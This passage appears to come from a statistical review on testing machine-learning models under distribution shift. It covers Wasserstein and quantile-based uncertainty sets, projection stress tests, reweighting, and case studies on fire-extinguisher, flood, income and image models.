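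A more general method for a fixed model is to centre the ball on the unknown source distribution and let the radius $r$ cover only the shift. As before, any transport penalty $\lambda$ gives a valid bound. The bound is $\lambda r$ plus the expected value, under the source distribution, of $\sup_z(\ell(z)-\lambda|z-X|)$, which the evaluator can estimate by averaging over the test cases. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, so does each case's contribution, and Hoeffding's inequality then limits the sampling error with 1,000 cases to 0.039 at 95% confidence, however many inputs there are. With a radius of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.5, the bound on the event in the running example is 0.25. Estimating it from 1,000 cases would typically give about 0.29 after adding the margin for sampling error. The evaluator has to choose the penalty without looking at those cases, for example by using a separate sample,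 and has to find the true supremum for each case.

This works because a bound on one model's loss can be valid even if the ball around the sample doesn't contain the source distribution. In Guo's portfolio experiment, the ball with a bootstrap radius of 0.029 contained the source distribution in none of the 4,000 test tasks, but its bound on the expected loss was valid in all of them. A radius calibrated to contain the distribution in 95% of tasks was almost five times as large. The coverage figures rely on an approximate distance, and about a third of the underlying computations did not meet the accuracy criterion, but the checks of the bounds did not use that distance. The smaller radius suits only the loss for which the evaluator calibrated it, and the data in this experiment came from an unshifted source.

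### Finding a number for the shift

The most direct evidence about future shifts is how much distributions have shifted before. An evaluator with data from 20 hospitals could measure how far the other 19 are from the one where the developers tested the model. If the next hospital's distance is exchangeable with these, meaning that every ordering of the 20 distances is equally likely, the largest of the 19 is a valid 95% radius. Guo proves this kind of guarantee for a procedure that also adjusts the radius to features of each task. With only 18 past distances, the procedure returns an infinite radius at the 95% level. The method for prediction sets in *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) also requires an estimate of future shift.

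With many inputs, these distances may reflect mostly sampling error. By the calculation above, two samples of 1,000 cases from the same 20-input distribution are at least 3.4 apart on average. An evaluator who took that figure as the size of a shift would mistake sampling error for a large shift. Comparing each input's quantiles across hospitals avoids this problem but misses changes in how the inputs depend on each other.

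Past shifts may also be a poor guide to future ones. Guo tested a radius calibrated for 95% coverage on a sequence of 1,500 time points with an abrupt change. With the calibration fixed, the ball covered 59% of the time points. A method that widened the radius after misses covered 95%, and its coverage recovered 123 observations after the change. In a separate experiment, a calibrated model covered 95% of tasks in familiar conditions, 76% in an unseen high range of the inputs and 19% when the form of the model was wrong. All these figures use an approximate distance. Adaptive methods need data from after the shift, so they can help monitor a deployed model but can't set the radius for a test before deployment.

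Published statistics can describe the deployment site itself. If a hospital reports that 12% of its patients are over 80, an evaluator can fix the 88% quantile of age at 80 without seeing any patient records. If the figure comes from 250 patients, its sampling margin is about 4 percentage points, which gives a level band of about 84% to 92%. A published mean or standard deviation can define a moment set in the same way. These figures are less helpful for setting a Wasserstein radius, because the difference between two means gives a lower limit on the order-1 distance but no upper limit. For example, if two hospitals report mean ages of 50 and 70, the distance between their age distributions is at least 20 years.

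Regulators sometimes supply the figures used to set the size. Il Idrissi and colleagues cite the European Banking Authority, which required banks' stress tests to use scenarios based on changes in daily value-at-risk percentiles, calculated from past data. Value at risk is a quantile of financial losses. Results are comparable across banks because every bank uses the same published scenario. But the scenario describes a severe event that the regulator wants banks to withstand, and has no stated probability of covering what will happen.

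### How well people state quantiles

When no data or official scenario exists, the evaluator has to ask experts, but people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for the 1% and 99% quantiles of unknown quantities. Of 1,000 true values, 426 fell outside the stated ranges, when about 20 should have. In another group, explaining the problem and giving feedback on earlier answers reduced the misses from 34% to 19%.

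These were general-knowledge questions, but one well-known test gives little reason to assume that specialists do better in their own field. In the 1970s, Mary Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven leading geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the seven ranges contained it. All seven engineers judged the same embankment, so one shared mistake could explain every miss.

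Suppose an expert gives 98% ranges for the future median and the future 90% quantile, and each range misses the true value 19% of the time. A quantile set built from both ranges then excludes the deployment distribution between 19% and 38% of the time. An evaluator can test experts on quantities with known values and widen their ranges accordingly.

Asking experts for a Wasserstein radius directly wouldn't avoid overconfidence. Few people have experience with average transport distances, so an expert would probably have to estimate a change in the mean or in some quantile, with the same overconfidence, and convert it to a radius.

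### What a radius means in quantile terms

Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that quantile constraints are easier to interpret than shifts defined by moments or divergences, partly because a quantile expresses the relative harm of underestimating and overestimating an input. The 90% quantile is the best single estimate if each unit of underestimation is nine times as bad as a unit of overestimation. This reading may help an inventory planner or a bank, but most people would find "nine tenths of patients are under 80" simpler. The paper's argument draws on examples and the mathematics of quantiles, so it doesn't show how well readers understand the resulting set.

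A quantile also keeps its meaning when the units change. An evaluator can restate a 90% quantile of 80,000 dollars in thousands of dollars or on a logarithmic scale and still have the same constraint. The meaning of a radius depends on the units. If a model uses age in years and income in thousands of dollars, a radius of 0.2 allows the average income to rise by 200 dollars, but the same radius allows a rise of only 20 cents if income is in dollars. Dividing each input by its standard deviation removes the units, but the meaning of the radius then depends on the dataset used to calculate the standard deviations.

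How the distance combines several inputs matters as much. Suppose the loss is the average of 20 inputs without range limits. If the distance is the sum of the changes in all the inputs, a radius of 0.2 can raise the expected loss by 0.01. If it is the largest change in any one input, the same radius can raise the expected loss by 0.2, because moving all 20 inputs by the same amount uses no more distance than moving one. *Multi-period Mean-Expectile Portfolio Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) shows the same effect in finance. When the distance adds up the changes in all the assets' returns, the penalty for uncertainty depends on the portfolio's largest holding. When the distance counts only the largest change, the penalty depends on the sum of the holdings.

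Even with one input and fixed units, a radius can allow more change than people expect. The table shows how far each of three summary figures, taken separately, can rise in the running example when the radius is 0.2.

| Ball | Mean, nominally 5 | Median, nominally 5 | 90% quantile, nominally 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 5.20 | 7 | 10 |
| Order 2 | 5.20 | 6.06 | 10 |
| Infinite order | 5.20 | 5.20 | 9.20 |

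With order 1, raising the median from 5 to 7 means moving the 20% of cases between those values up to 7. They move by 1 on average, which uses the whole budget. Moving the 90% quantile to 10 requires a Wasserstein distance of only 0.05, because it moves 10% of cases by 0.5 on average. In general, raising a single quantile by a small amount $t$ requires a distance of about half the density at that quantile times $t^2$. Moving a quantile in a thin tail therefore uses the least budget, although a small change in the tail may matter most to the model.

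Converting an expert's statement into a radius can also allow larger shifts than the expert described. Suppose the expert expects every case to rise by 0.5, up to the maximum of 10. An order-1 ball needs a radius of 0.49 to include this shift, but it then also includes distributions with a median of 8.1. An evaluator who reports a radius should add a table like the one above, so that people who know the field can object to it.

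### What a list of quantiles leaves out

A quantile set can also mislead readers. If they are told that half of cases are at or below 5 and 90% are at or below 9, they will probably picture a smooth distribution, but the set also includes one with every case at 5, 9 or 10.

Separate quantiles also leave dependence open, so if two inputs each exceed 9 in 10% of cases, both may exceed it in the same 10%. A joint Wasserstein ball limits this even if nobody considered dependence. Suppose the two inputs are independent and uniform from 0 to 10, and distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the two inputs. An order-1 ball of radius 0.05 then allows both inputs to exceed 9 in at most 6% of cases. With a radius of 0.2, the limit is 12%, which is higher than the quantile set's 10% because the ball also lets each input exceed 9 more often.

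Leaving an input off the list also causes problems. If the evaluator specifies quantiles for age and income but not for blood pressure, the set can let blood pressure take any value in its range, which may make the bound useless. If the evaluator instead keeps the distribution of blood pressure fixed, the bound doesn't cover a new monitor that reads 5 points too high. A single radius allows some movement in every input, including those nobody thought to list. Whether it allows enough to cover the faulty monitor depends on how the distance weighs 5 points of blood pressure against a year of age or 1,000 dollars of income.

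## Stress tests that shift a chosen quantile

An evaluator may want to know how a model would perform if one percentile of the data changed and little else did. They can test this with a projection, which is the distribution closest to the nominal one among those that meet a stated constraint, such as a median wage of 1,800 dollars. They run the model on this distribution instead of searching for the worst case.

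### One nearby distribution instead of the worst one

Suppose the 90% quantile in the running example rises from 9 to 9.5. Many distributions have this new quantile, including one with every case at 9.5. The one closest to the uniform distribution differs from it only in that all the cases between 9 and 9.5 are now at 9.5.

| Loss | Nominal expectation | Projection | Worst case with a 90% quantile of 9.5 |
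|---|---|---|---|
| The input itself | 5 | 5.01 | 9.55 |
| The event that the input is at least 9.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 |
| The excess over 8 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 1.55 |

The projection belongs to the quantile set, so a model's expected loss under it can't exceed the worst-case risk over that set but can be far lower. A model that does well on the projection may still fail on every case under another distribution with the same 90% quantile, so the projection gives no upper bound on risk. A bad result is more informative because it shows that even a small shift can do harm.

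The projection's order-2 Wasserstein distance from the uniform distribution is about 0.065, and no distribution within that distance gives the event a probability above 0.10. The projection is therefore also the worst case over the ball for this loss, but only because the quantile moved exactly to the point where the model starts to fail. It is not the worst case for the mean, which is 5.01 under the projection but can reach 5.06 within the same ball. An evaluator who reports a projection could add the worst case over the ball of the same radius, which bounds the loss for every shift of that size or smaller.

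### The exact projection

Il Idrissi and colleagues set four requirements for a stress test. The shift should be understandable to experts, not depend on special properties of the model or the data, stay close to the nominal distribution, and include inputs that are rare or absent in the data. To meet these requirements, they constrain quantiles and measure closeness by the order-2 Wasserstein distance.

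These stress tests use two kinds of shift. A quantile shift moves one quantile through a series of values between two limits. A domain dilatation widens or narrows the input's range around its midpoint. The intensity of either shift runs from −1 to 1, with no change at 0. The evaluator plots the model's behaviour against this intensity.

For a single input, the projection is a least-squares problem on quantile functions:

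$$\min_{Q}\int_0^1\big(Q(a)-Q_0(a)\big)^2da\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad Q(\alpha_k)\le b_k\le Q(\alpha_k^+),\quad k=1,\dots,K.$$

Here $Q$ must never decrease, and $Q(\alpha_k^+)$ is its value just above the level $\alpha_k$. The constraint is the one that defines the quantile set, so cases ranked between $\alpha_k$ and $\alpha_{k+1}$ must lie between $b_k$ and $b_{k+1}$. A case that is already there can stay, and any other case should move to the nearer end:

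$$Q^*(a)=\min\{\max(Q_0(a),\,b_k),\,b_{k+1}\},\qquad \alpha_k<a<\alpha_{k+1}.$$

If the evaluator leaves the ends of the range free, then $b_0=-\infty$ and $b_{K+1}=\infty$, with $\alpha_0=0$ and $\alpha_{K+1}=1$. No permitted quantile function is closer to $Q_0$ than this solution at any level, so none is closer overall. Il Idrissi and colleagues write the same solution as a list of intervals of levels. The argument doesn't depend on squaring the gap or on the units, so the solution is the same for every finite order and after any increasing change of scale, such as taking logarithms.

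The worst case over a quantile set is also constrained by these intervals, but it moves each interval's mass to the point of highest loss in that interval, whereas the projection moves each case to the nearest permitted point. In the example, the projection puts a mass of 0.05 at 9.5 and leaves no cases between 9 and 9.5. If the quantile had fallen to 8.5 instead, the cases between 8.5 and 9 would have moved down to 8.5.

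This solution exists only because a 90% quantile can have more than one value. Exactly 90% of the projected cases lie at or below 9, so software that returns the smallest 90% quantile would still report 9. *Reverse Sensitivity Analysis for Risk Modelling* (Pesenti, 2021) proves that under this one-sided definition, an upward shift has no closest distribution. Moving the cases between 8.99 and 9.5 up to 9.5 would achieve the shift, but moving only those between 8.999 and 9.5 would achieve it with a smaller change, and the lower limit can always be set closer to 9. Pesenti suggests constraining the average of the quantiles between two levels instead.

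The gap between 9 and 9.5 is a bigger problem for testing. Suppose a model fails on exactly the inputs between 9.1 and 9.4. Its failure rate is 3% on the uniform distribution and zero on the projection, so the stress test would show an improvement.

### Filling the gap with polynomials

To fill the gap, Il Idrissi and colleagues require a continuous quantile function made of polynomials, one for each stretch between neighbouring levels. Each polynomial must take the required values at both ends, so the input needs a finite range. On a stretch from $t_0$ to $t_1$, the computer chooses the coefficients $s$ that minimize

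$$s^\top Ms-2s^\top r.$$

This is the squared gap as a function of the coefficients, up to a constant. The matrix $M$ contains the integrals of products of powers of $a$, and the vector $r$ contains the integrals of each power times $Q_0(a)$.

The polynomial must also never decrease, which means that its derivative must be non-negative at every level in the stretch. A known theorem makes these infinitely many conditions manageable. A polynomial of even degree is non-negative between $t_0$ and $t_1$ exactly when it has the form

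$$Z(a)+(a-t_0)(t_1-a)W(a),$$

where $Z$ and $W$ are sums of squared polynomials. A similar formula covers odd degrees. Semidefinite programming can handle sums of squares, so each stretch becomes a separate convex problem with a unique solution. In tests with degrees from 2 to 50, the average solving time rose roughly linearly with the degree, and degrees up to 7 often gave a good fit.

Smoothing can change the scenario considerably. If the running example uses straight lines and keeps the range at 0 to 10, the quantile function rises from 0 to 9.5 over the first 90% of cases and from 9.5 to 10 over the rest. The event still has probability 0.10, but the mean rises to 5.25 and the expected excess to 0.28, because almost every case has moved. Using higher-degree polynomials or fixing more quantiles keeps the other cases closer to their original values.

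The polynomial's degree matters most when the range widens. If an evaluator widens the range of the running example from [0, 10] to [−5, 15], the exact projection doesn't change, because the uniform distribution already has no cases outside the new range. The whole effect comes from the smoothing. A straight line puts 25% of cases above 10, compared with 11% for the best cubic and 6.5% for the best polynomial of degree 5.

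Il Idrissi and colleagues chose the degree by inspecting the solutions and checking that higher degrees barely improved the fit. They acknowledge the need for a better rule. Even when the overall fit is stable, the share of cases in the new part of the range, which the evaluator wanted to explore, may not be.

Pesenti describes another way to smooth, which penalizes large differences between neighbouring values of the quantile function. It requires a smoothing parameter instead of a degree, which the evaluator can choose by cross-validation. Constraining the expected shortfall instead of a quantile avoids the point mass. If the mean of the top tenth must rise by 0.5, the closest distribution raises every case there by 0.5, which still leaves a gap just below those cases.

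### Moving inputs without changing their ranks

With several inputs, the evaluator also has to decide which new values go together. Il Idrissi and colleagues move each input $j$ separately, using the map

$$T_j(x)=Q_j^*(F_j(x)).$$

Here $F_j$ is the input's nominal distribution function, so the new value has the same rank as the old one. A patient who was older than 80% of the others is still older than 80% of them after the shift. Inputs that the evaluator doesn't shift keep their values.

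If every new quantile function strictly increases, the map preserves the copula and therefore all rank correlations. The exact projection violates this condition because the cases it moves to 9.5 become tied. Requiring a strict increase may leave no closest distribution, so Il Idrissi and colleagues allow ties in the optimization. They report that the smoothed solutions in both of their case studies had no ties.

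Moving the inputs separately also reaches the new distribution at the lowest transport cost. Alfonsi and Jourdain (2013), in *A remark on the optimal transport between two probability measures*, prove this for distributions with the same copula when the transport cost is a sum of one term per input. The result applies to order 2, where the cost is the squared Euclidean distance, but does not hold in general for order 1, because the Euclidean distance is not such a sum. With order 2, shifting 20 inputs means solving 20 problems with one input each, whereas finding the worst case over their quantile set could involve billions of cells.

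When distance is measured this way, the evaluator doesn't have to require the copula to stay the same. The squared distance between two joint distributions is at least the sum of the squared distances between their marginals, and the rank-preserving map attains this lower bound. The stressed distribution closest to the nominal one therefore has the same copula.

Real shifts may not preserve dependence. Even when they do, preserving the variables' ranks does not preserve the relation between their values. Suppose a test changes 80-year-old patients' ages to 85 but leaves their blood pressure unchanged. If blood pressure rises with age, these patients' blood pressure will be too low for their new age, and the test will misrepresent an older population. Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend testing changes in dependence separately from changes in the marginals, so that evaluators can distinguish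 their effects.

### A classifier for acoustic fire extinguishers

One of the two case studies uses 15,390 experiments in which sound waves from subwoofers blew air at burning gasoline, kerosene or thinner. The fire went out in 48.97% of them. A neural network with one layer of 100 neurons predicted the outcome from the fuel, the tank size, the distance to the flame, the sound's frequency and loudness, and the airflow. Its accuracy was 95.15% on the training cases and 94.26% on the validation cases.

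Il Idrissi and colleagues shifted only the airflow, moving its 80% quantile from 12 metres per second to values between 9.5 and 14.5. They also fixed the minimum, the maximum and eleven quantiles from the 10% to the 60% level, and used polynomials of degree up to 9. They chose the 80% quantile because it lies close to a point where the network's predictions change. The network predicted that the fire would go out in every recorded case with an airflow above 12.3.

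As the quantile rose, the network predicted that more fires would go out. Larger shifts in either direction changed more predictions. The importance of each input, measured by its contribution to the variation in the predictions, stayed about the same.

Small changes in airflow could reverse predictions for cases that started near 12, but not for those that started between 7 and 10 or between 13 and 17. Small changes also altered some predictions for cases that started below 5, although the constraints should have preserved the lower part of the distribution. Il Idrissi and colleagues don't interpret the results below 5 because they designed the test for high airflows. They recommend a separate test for low ones.

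They conclude that the network is robust to these shifts except in a narrow interval around the boundary. The evidence is limited because they counted changed predictions rather than errors. Nobody repeated the experiments at the shifted airflows, and a stronger airflow should put out more fires, so even a perfect model's predictions would change. The sound waves also create the airflow, so changing it while the frequency, loudness and distance stay the same may describe experiments that could never happen.

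### A river model and its imitation

The other case study uses a simplified formula for a river's highest water level in a year, which engineers use in flood safety studies:

$$\text{level}=Z_v+\left(\frac{q}{B\,K_s\sqrt{(Z_m-Z_v)/L}}\right)^{3/5}.$$

Here $q$ is the flow rate, $B$ and $L$ are the river's width and length, and $Z_m$ and $Z_v$ are the upstream and downstream levels. The coefficient $K_s$ describes the riverbed and ranges from about 3 for thick algae to 90 for smooth concrete. Its nominal distribution is normal with mean 35 and standard deviation 5, truncated at 20 and 50. A copula links some of the inputs, with a correlation of 0.5 between flow rate and $K_s$.

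Il Idrissi and colleagues varied the width of the range of $K_s$ from half the original (27.5 to 42.5) to double the original (5 to 65), while making fixed changes to three other inputs. For the flow rate, they raised the maximum from 3,000 to 3,200 cubic metres per second, raised the 15% quantile by 75, lowered the 75% quantile by 125 and left the median unchanged. They made smaller changes to the river's length and the upstream level. They simulated 100,000 cases at each intensity.

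As the range of $K_s$ widened, the maximum water level rose steeply, but the mean, the standard deviation, the minimum and the limits of the central 95% hardly changed. The maximum rose because lowering $K_s$ from 20 to 5 multiplies the second term of the formula by $4^{0.6}$, or about 2.3. $K_s$ also became a more important input, while the flow rate and the downstream level became less important and almost equal to each other.

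Every case with $K_s$ below 20 comes from the smoothing polynomials, here of degree up to 12, so the frequency of the highest water levels depends on the smoothing. The stable 97.5% quantile is therefore weak evidence that extreme floods would remain rare if the riverbed were rougher.

The version of the study published in 2024 also tests a surrogate model, a neural network trained on 500,000 simulated cases to imitate the formula. The surrogate had three hidden layers of 64 neurons and explained 99.5% of the variance in the water level, both in those cases and in 50,000 validation cases. Under the same shifts, it reproduced the mean, the spread and the central 95% but missed the rise in the maximum. Il Idrissi and colleagues advise against using it to study rare events.

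This is the most convincing of their results. The formula gives the right answer for every shifted case, so the difference is an error in the surrogate and not just a changed prediction. Validation cases from the original range could not have revealed this error, but comparing the surrogate with the formula at a few inputs with $K_s$ near 5 probably would have, without any projection.

### Shifting means on a scale set by quantiles

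*Evaluating black-box vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-constrained data perturbations* (Monteiro and Loubes, 2026) also uses order-2 projections but constrains the mean of an input. The projection to the new mean moves every case by the same amount, because equal moves give the smallest sum of squares for a given total. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of cases. Other constraints require a small optimization for each case, which balances the squared distance moved against the change in the constrained quantity.

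Monteiro and Loubes use quantiles to make shifts in different inputs comparable. If $m$ is the original mean and $\tau$ the intensity, the new mean is

$$t=\begin{cases}m+\tau\,\big(Q_0(0.95)-m\big), & 0\le\tau\le1,\\[2pt] m+\tau\,\big(m-Q_0(0.05)\big), & -1\le\tau<0.\end{cases}$$

The stress tests use 21 values of $\tau$. The scale for $\tau$ comes from *Explaining Machine Learning Models using Entropic Variable Projection* (2018), which reweights cases instead of moving them.

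The largest shifts on this scale are extreme. In the running example, $\tau=1$ moves every case up by 4.5, which raises the mean from 5 to 9.5 and puts 45% of cases above the original maximum of 10. A positive $\tau$ can also lower an input instead of raising it. Monteiro and Loubes assume that the mean lies between the two quantiles, but if an input is zero for more than 95% of people and positive for the rest, its 95% quantile is zero, which is below the mean.

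In one of their experiments, they trained four kinds of classifier on the Adult Income dataset (48,842 people, 37 features) to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The share of people predicted to earn that much rose with education, and with average age up to about 50. Shifting age or education changed nearly 10% of the predictions.

In the same experiment, Monteiro and Loubes measured fairness by dividing the share of women predicted to have a high income by the corresponding share of men, with 1 as the ideal. Raising the average capital gain in the dataset, without regard to sex, improved this ratio even though the classifier stayed the same. A company could therefore make an unfair classifier look fairer by choosing how to shift the data, a practice known as fairwashing.

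Another experiment uses Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of ten types of clothing, shoes and bags. A convolutional network with 390,410 parameters reached 91% accuracy on the original test images. Monteiro and Loubes changed the average brightness by adding the same amount to every pixel, then clipped the results to the valid range. Brightening changed almost 20% of the predicted labels, while darkening had little effect. On the brightest images, the network predicted fewer sandals and sneakers and more ankle boots.

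Monteiro and Loubes say they can't compute accuracy on shifted data because they have no true labels. For brightness this seems too cautious, since a brighter picture of a sandal still shows a sandal. If the original labels still apply and 20% of predictions changed, accuracy on the brightened images must be between 71% (if every changed prediction had been right before) and 89% (if all the network's original mistakes became correct).

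### Choosing which quantile to move

Il Idrissi and colleagues prefer quantiles to moments partly because quantiles are easy to state. This is a stronger reason than their argument that quantiles always exist, which matters little for their method because it requires every input to have a finite variance and therefore a mean. Quantiles also let the evaluator shift one part of the distribution. In the running example, raising the mean by 0.5 moves every case, while raising the 90% quantile by 0.5 moves only 5% of them. Both shifts double the failure probability to 0.10, but the quantile shift shows which cases are responsible.

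The disadvantage is that the result depends on which quantile the evaluator moves. Raising the median from 5 to 5.5 leaves the failure probability at 0.05. Raising the 95% quantile from 9.5 to 10 also leaves it at 0.05, because the cases that move already fail. A shift of 0.5 changes the failure probability only for quantiles from the 90% level up to just below the 95% level. A developer who knows where the model fails can choose a quantile that tests its weak points, as in the fire-extinguisher study, or one that avoids them.

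People who know the deployment site could choose the quantiles before anyone sees the model's results. The evaluator could also shift many quantiles in turn and report every result, which takes only one more round of predictions for each shift. But testing quantiles one at a time misses the effect of several moving together. In the running example, raising any single quantile by 0.5 increases the mean by at most 0.0125, while raising all of them by 0.5, up to the maximum of 10, increases it by 0.49.

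## Worst-case tests that keep the original labels

When an evaluator moves a test case to a new input, the correct label may change, and nobody has recorded the new one. Reweighting avoids this problem because it changes only how much each recorded case counts, but it can't show how the model behaves on inputs outside the test set. Each method relies on an assumption about labels, and the estimate can be worse than the original test result if that assumption is wrong.

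### Two assumptions about labels

Suppose a healthy patient has a blood-test reading of 9, and the evaluator moves it to 9.5. If the shift represents a machine that now reads 0.5 too high, the patient is still healthy, so the label is still correct. If it represents a real change in the blood, the patient may be ill. Keeping the original label therefore assumes that the shift changes only the recording, not the patient. Monteiro and Loubes argue that limiting the Wasserstein distance keeps shifted data plausible, but even a plausible input can have a different correct label from the original.

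Reweighting assumes covariate shift, which means that cases with the same inputs have the same mix of labels as before. It could describe a hospital with older patients, but not the faulty machine, which reads 9.5 for patients whose true value is 9.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* compared the two methods on a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. One simulated shift increased the share of less active users. Another imitated a database fault by setting recorded activity to zero for a random half of users. The table gives each method's average error in estimating the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that ranges from 0 to 1.

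| Shift | Assume no change | Reweight cases | Move cases, keep labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inactive users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity wrongly recorded as zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only when its assumption held. After the database fault, many users with zero recorded activity were still listening, but reweighting treated them like users who had really stopped and were likely to cancel. When both changes happened together, both methods did worse than assuming no change. The evaluator can't tell from the inputs alone which kind of shift has occurred and needs other evidence, such as a log of failed database operations.

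Reweighting also needs data from every region where the deployment distribution has cases. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) warns that weights can't recover regions missing from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an intensive care unit, where events occur that never happen in an emergency department, so emergency department records can't show how a model would handle them.

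### Meeting a quantile constraint with weights

Suppose 10% of test cases have a value above 9, and the evaluator expects 20% to do so at deployment. The value 9 changes from the 90% quantile to the 80% quantile. To reproduce this shift, the evaluator gives each case above 9 a weight of $0.2/0.1=2$ and every other case a weight of $0.8/0.9=8/9$, then takes the weighted average of the recorded losses. With more quantiles, each case in interval $k$ gets the weight $p'_k/p_k$, where $p_k$ and $p'_k$ are the interval's old and new masses.

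These weights leave the proportions within each interval unchanged, so the weighted distribution is the closest to the recorded one, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, among those with the required masses. Using them also assumes that future cases above 9 will differ from the recorded ones only in how common they are. If most of the new cases are close to 10, the weighted average will be wrong even if labels depend on inputs exactly as before.

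Unequal weights make the estimate noisier. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{n}{\sum_k (p'_k)^2/p_k}.$$

Here 1,000 cases carry about as much information as 900 equally weighted ones, if losses vary about as much above the threshold as below it. Raising a share from 1% to 20% would reduce the effective size to about 215, and ten cases would then carry a fifth of the total weight.

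The same approach works with several inputs. The closest reweighting multiplies each test case's weight by one factor per input, and a computer can find the factors by repeatedly correcting one input's shares at a time. Only cells that contain test cases matter, so 20 inputs with three intervals each require at most one weight per test case instead of one for each of billions of cells. But the test cases may not include the combinations of inputs needed to meet all the constraints at once.

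### Exponential tilting for a mean

A constraint on the mean leads to weights that change gradually. *Explaining Machine Learning Models using Entropic Variable Projection* finds the closest reweighting in Kullback–Leibler divergence that gives a chosen function $\Phi$ the average $t$. Its weights have the form

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\xi\Phi(X_i)}}{\frac1n\sum_j e^{\xi\Phi(X_j)}},$$

where the evaluator adjusts $\xi$ until the weighted average of $\Phi$ equals $t$. The target must lie strictly between the smallest and largest recorded values of $\Phi$. Several constraints require one $\xi$ each, and finding them is a convex problem. The method needs no further predictions from the model.

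If $\Phi$ is the input itself, the weights rise or fall exponentially with the input, which is why statisticians call this exponential tilting. If $\Phi$ equals 1 above 9 and 0 elsewhere, a target of 0.2 again gives the weights 2 and 8/9. For the running example, the next table compares these shifts with the quantile projection, which moves the cases between 8 and 9 up to 9.

| Shift | Mean | Event that the input is at least 9.5 | Excess over 8 | Effective size of 1,000 cases |
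|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1,000 |
| Move cases until 20% are at 9 or above | 5.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | Not applicable |
| Reweight until 20% are above 9 | 5.50 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 900 |
| Tilt until the mean is 5.5 | 5.50 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 970 |

The two reweightings give the same mean, but the quantile constraint doubles the failure probability while tilting raises it by only about a third. Moving the cases doesn't raise it, because they stop at 9.

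Reweighting also shifts every input related to the chosen one. If blood pressure rises with age, giving older patients more weight raises the average blood pressure too. This usually produces a more realistic older population than changing ages alone, but the evaluator can't tell which of the two inputs affected the loss. Constraining the average blood pressure to stay fixed helps separate their effects.

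Risk managers use similar projections in reverse stress tests, which start from a bad outcome and look for a plausible model that produces it. Kroell, Pesenti and Jaimungal (2022), in *Stressing Dynamic Loss Models*, start from a process in which losses of random size arrive at random times. They then find the closest process, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose value at risk (a quantile of the total loss) equals a required level. In the new process, the rate and size of losses depend on the time and on the losses so far, which they did not in the original.

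### The worst group of a given size

To find a worst case by reweighting, the evaluator has to limit the weights, since otherwise a single test case could receive all of them. Li and colleagues consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the original population, which means that no weight can exceed $1/\alpha$. Let $Z$ be the attributes that may define a group, such as age and race, and let $\mu(Z)$ be the average loss among cases with those attributes. The worst-case risk is then the expected shortfall of $\mu(Z)$, the mean of its highest share $\alpha$:

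$$W_\alpha=\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\max(\mu(Z)-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $\eta$ is the cut-off above which a case belongs to the worst group. Using $\mu(Z)$ instead of individual losses matters when errors are partly random. If a model errs at random on 10% of cases, selecting by individual loss would put those cases in a "group" with an error rate of 100%, but no attribute would identify them. The method assumes that within each combination of attributes, the labels and all other inputs keep the same distribution.

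This set fixes neither quantiles nor moments. It limits how much any event's probability can grow, which also limits the quantiles: if no weight exceeds 2, the median must stay between the original 25% and 75% quantiles. An evaluator can combine this limit with fixed quantiles, which in the running example gives these worst cases:

| Loss | Nominal expectation | Quantiles 5 and 9 | No weight above 2 | Both |
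|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input itself | 5 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 6.05 |
| The event that the input is at least 9.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The excess over 8 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Combining the quantile constraints with the weight limit helps because the quantiles keep weight from moving between intervals, while the limit keeps it from concentrating on one point. For a finite test set with known losses, the worst case can be found by solving a linear program with one unknown per test case.

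In practice $\mu$ is unknown, so Li and colleagues train a second model on one part of the data to predict the loss from $Z$. They use it to select the worst group in another part, then correct the predicted losses with the recorded ones. The corrected figure is essentially the selected group's recorded average loss, so it tends to be too low if the second model selects the wrong group. They prove that the corrected figure's error shrinks at the usual square-root rate even if the second model learns somewhat more slowly.

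Li and colleagues applied the method to four models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner whose ideal dose can vary tenfold between patients. The data covered 4,788 patients. Linear regression did about as well as the more complex models, even in the worst 5%, but all four had much higher losses there, up to six times the average. Li and colleagues suggest setting $\alpha$ to the share of a real group. In these data, 5% is the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

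### Changing one decision and keeping the patients

The worst-performing group may consist of unusual patients when the evaluator wants to know how the model performs with unusual doctors. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore separate the variables whose distribution must stay fixed from those that may change. Their method searches for the worst subsample of a given size in which the fixed variables have the same joint distribution as in the full data. For a model that diagnoses sepsis, they fixed demographics and disease status and let doctors' test ordering change. Fixing the joint distribution is a much stronger constraint than fixing a list of quantiles, since it preserves the variables' marginals and the dependence between them.

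The method assumes that the distribution of everything else stays the same among patients with the same fixed variables and the same testing decision. This assumption fails if doctors originally tested patients who looked especially ill in ways the records don't show. A hospital that tests more widely would then see different results among its tested patients.

Thams and colleagues object that a plausible subsample size is hard to choose. In their simulation, where doctors test about 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones, the worst case for any subsample smaller than 27% is again the unrealistic hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. They instead shift the log-odds of a decision by a limited amount $\delta$. Raising a testing rate from 11% to 23%, for example, requires a $\delta$ of 0.88. This amounts to exponential tilting within each group of patients, and $\delta$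 can differ between groups. The resulting set contains only distributions in this parametric family, while a quantile or moment set contains every distribution that meets its quantile or moment constraints.

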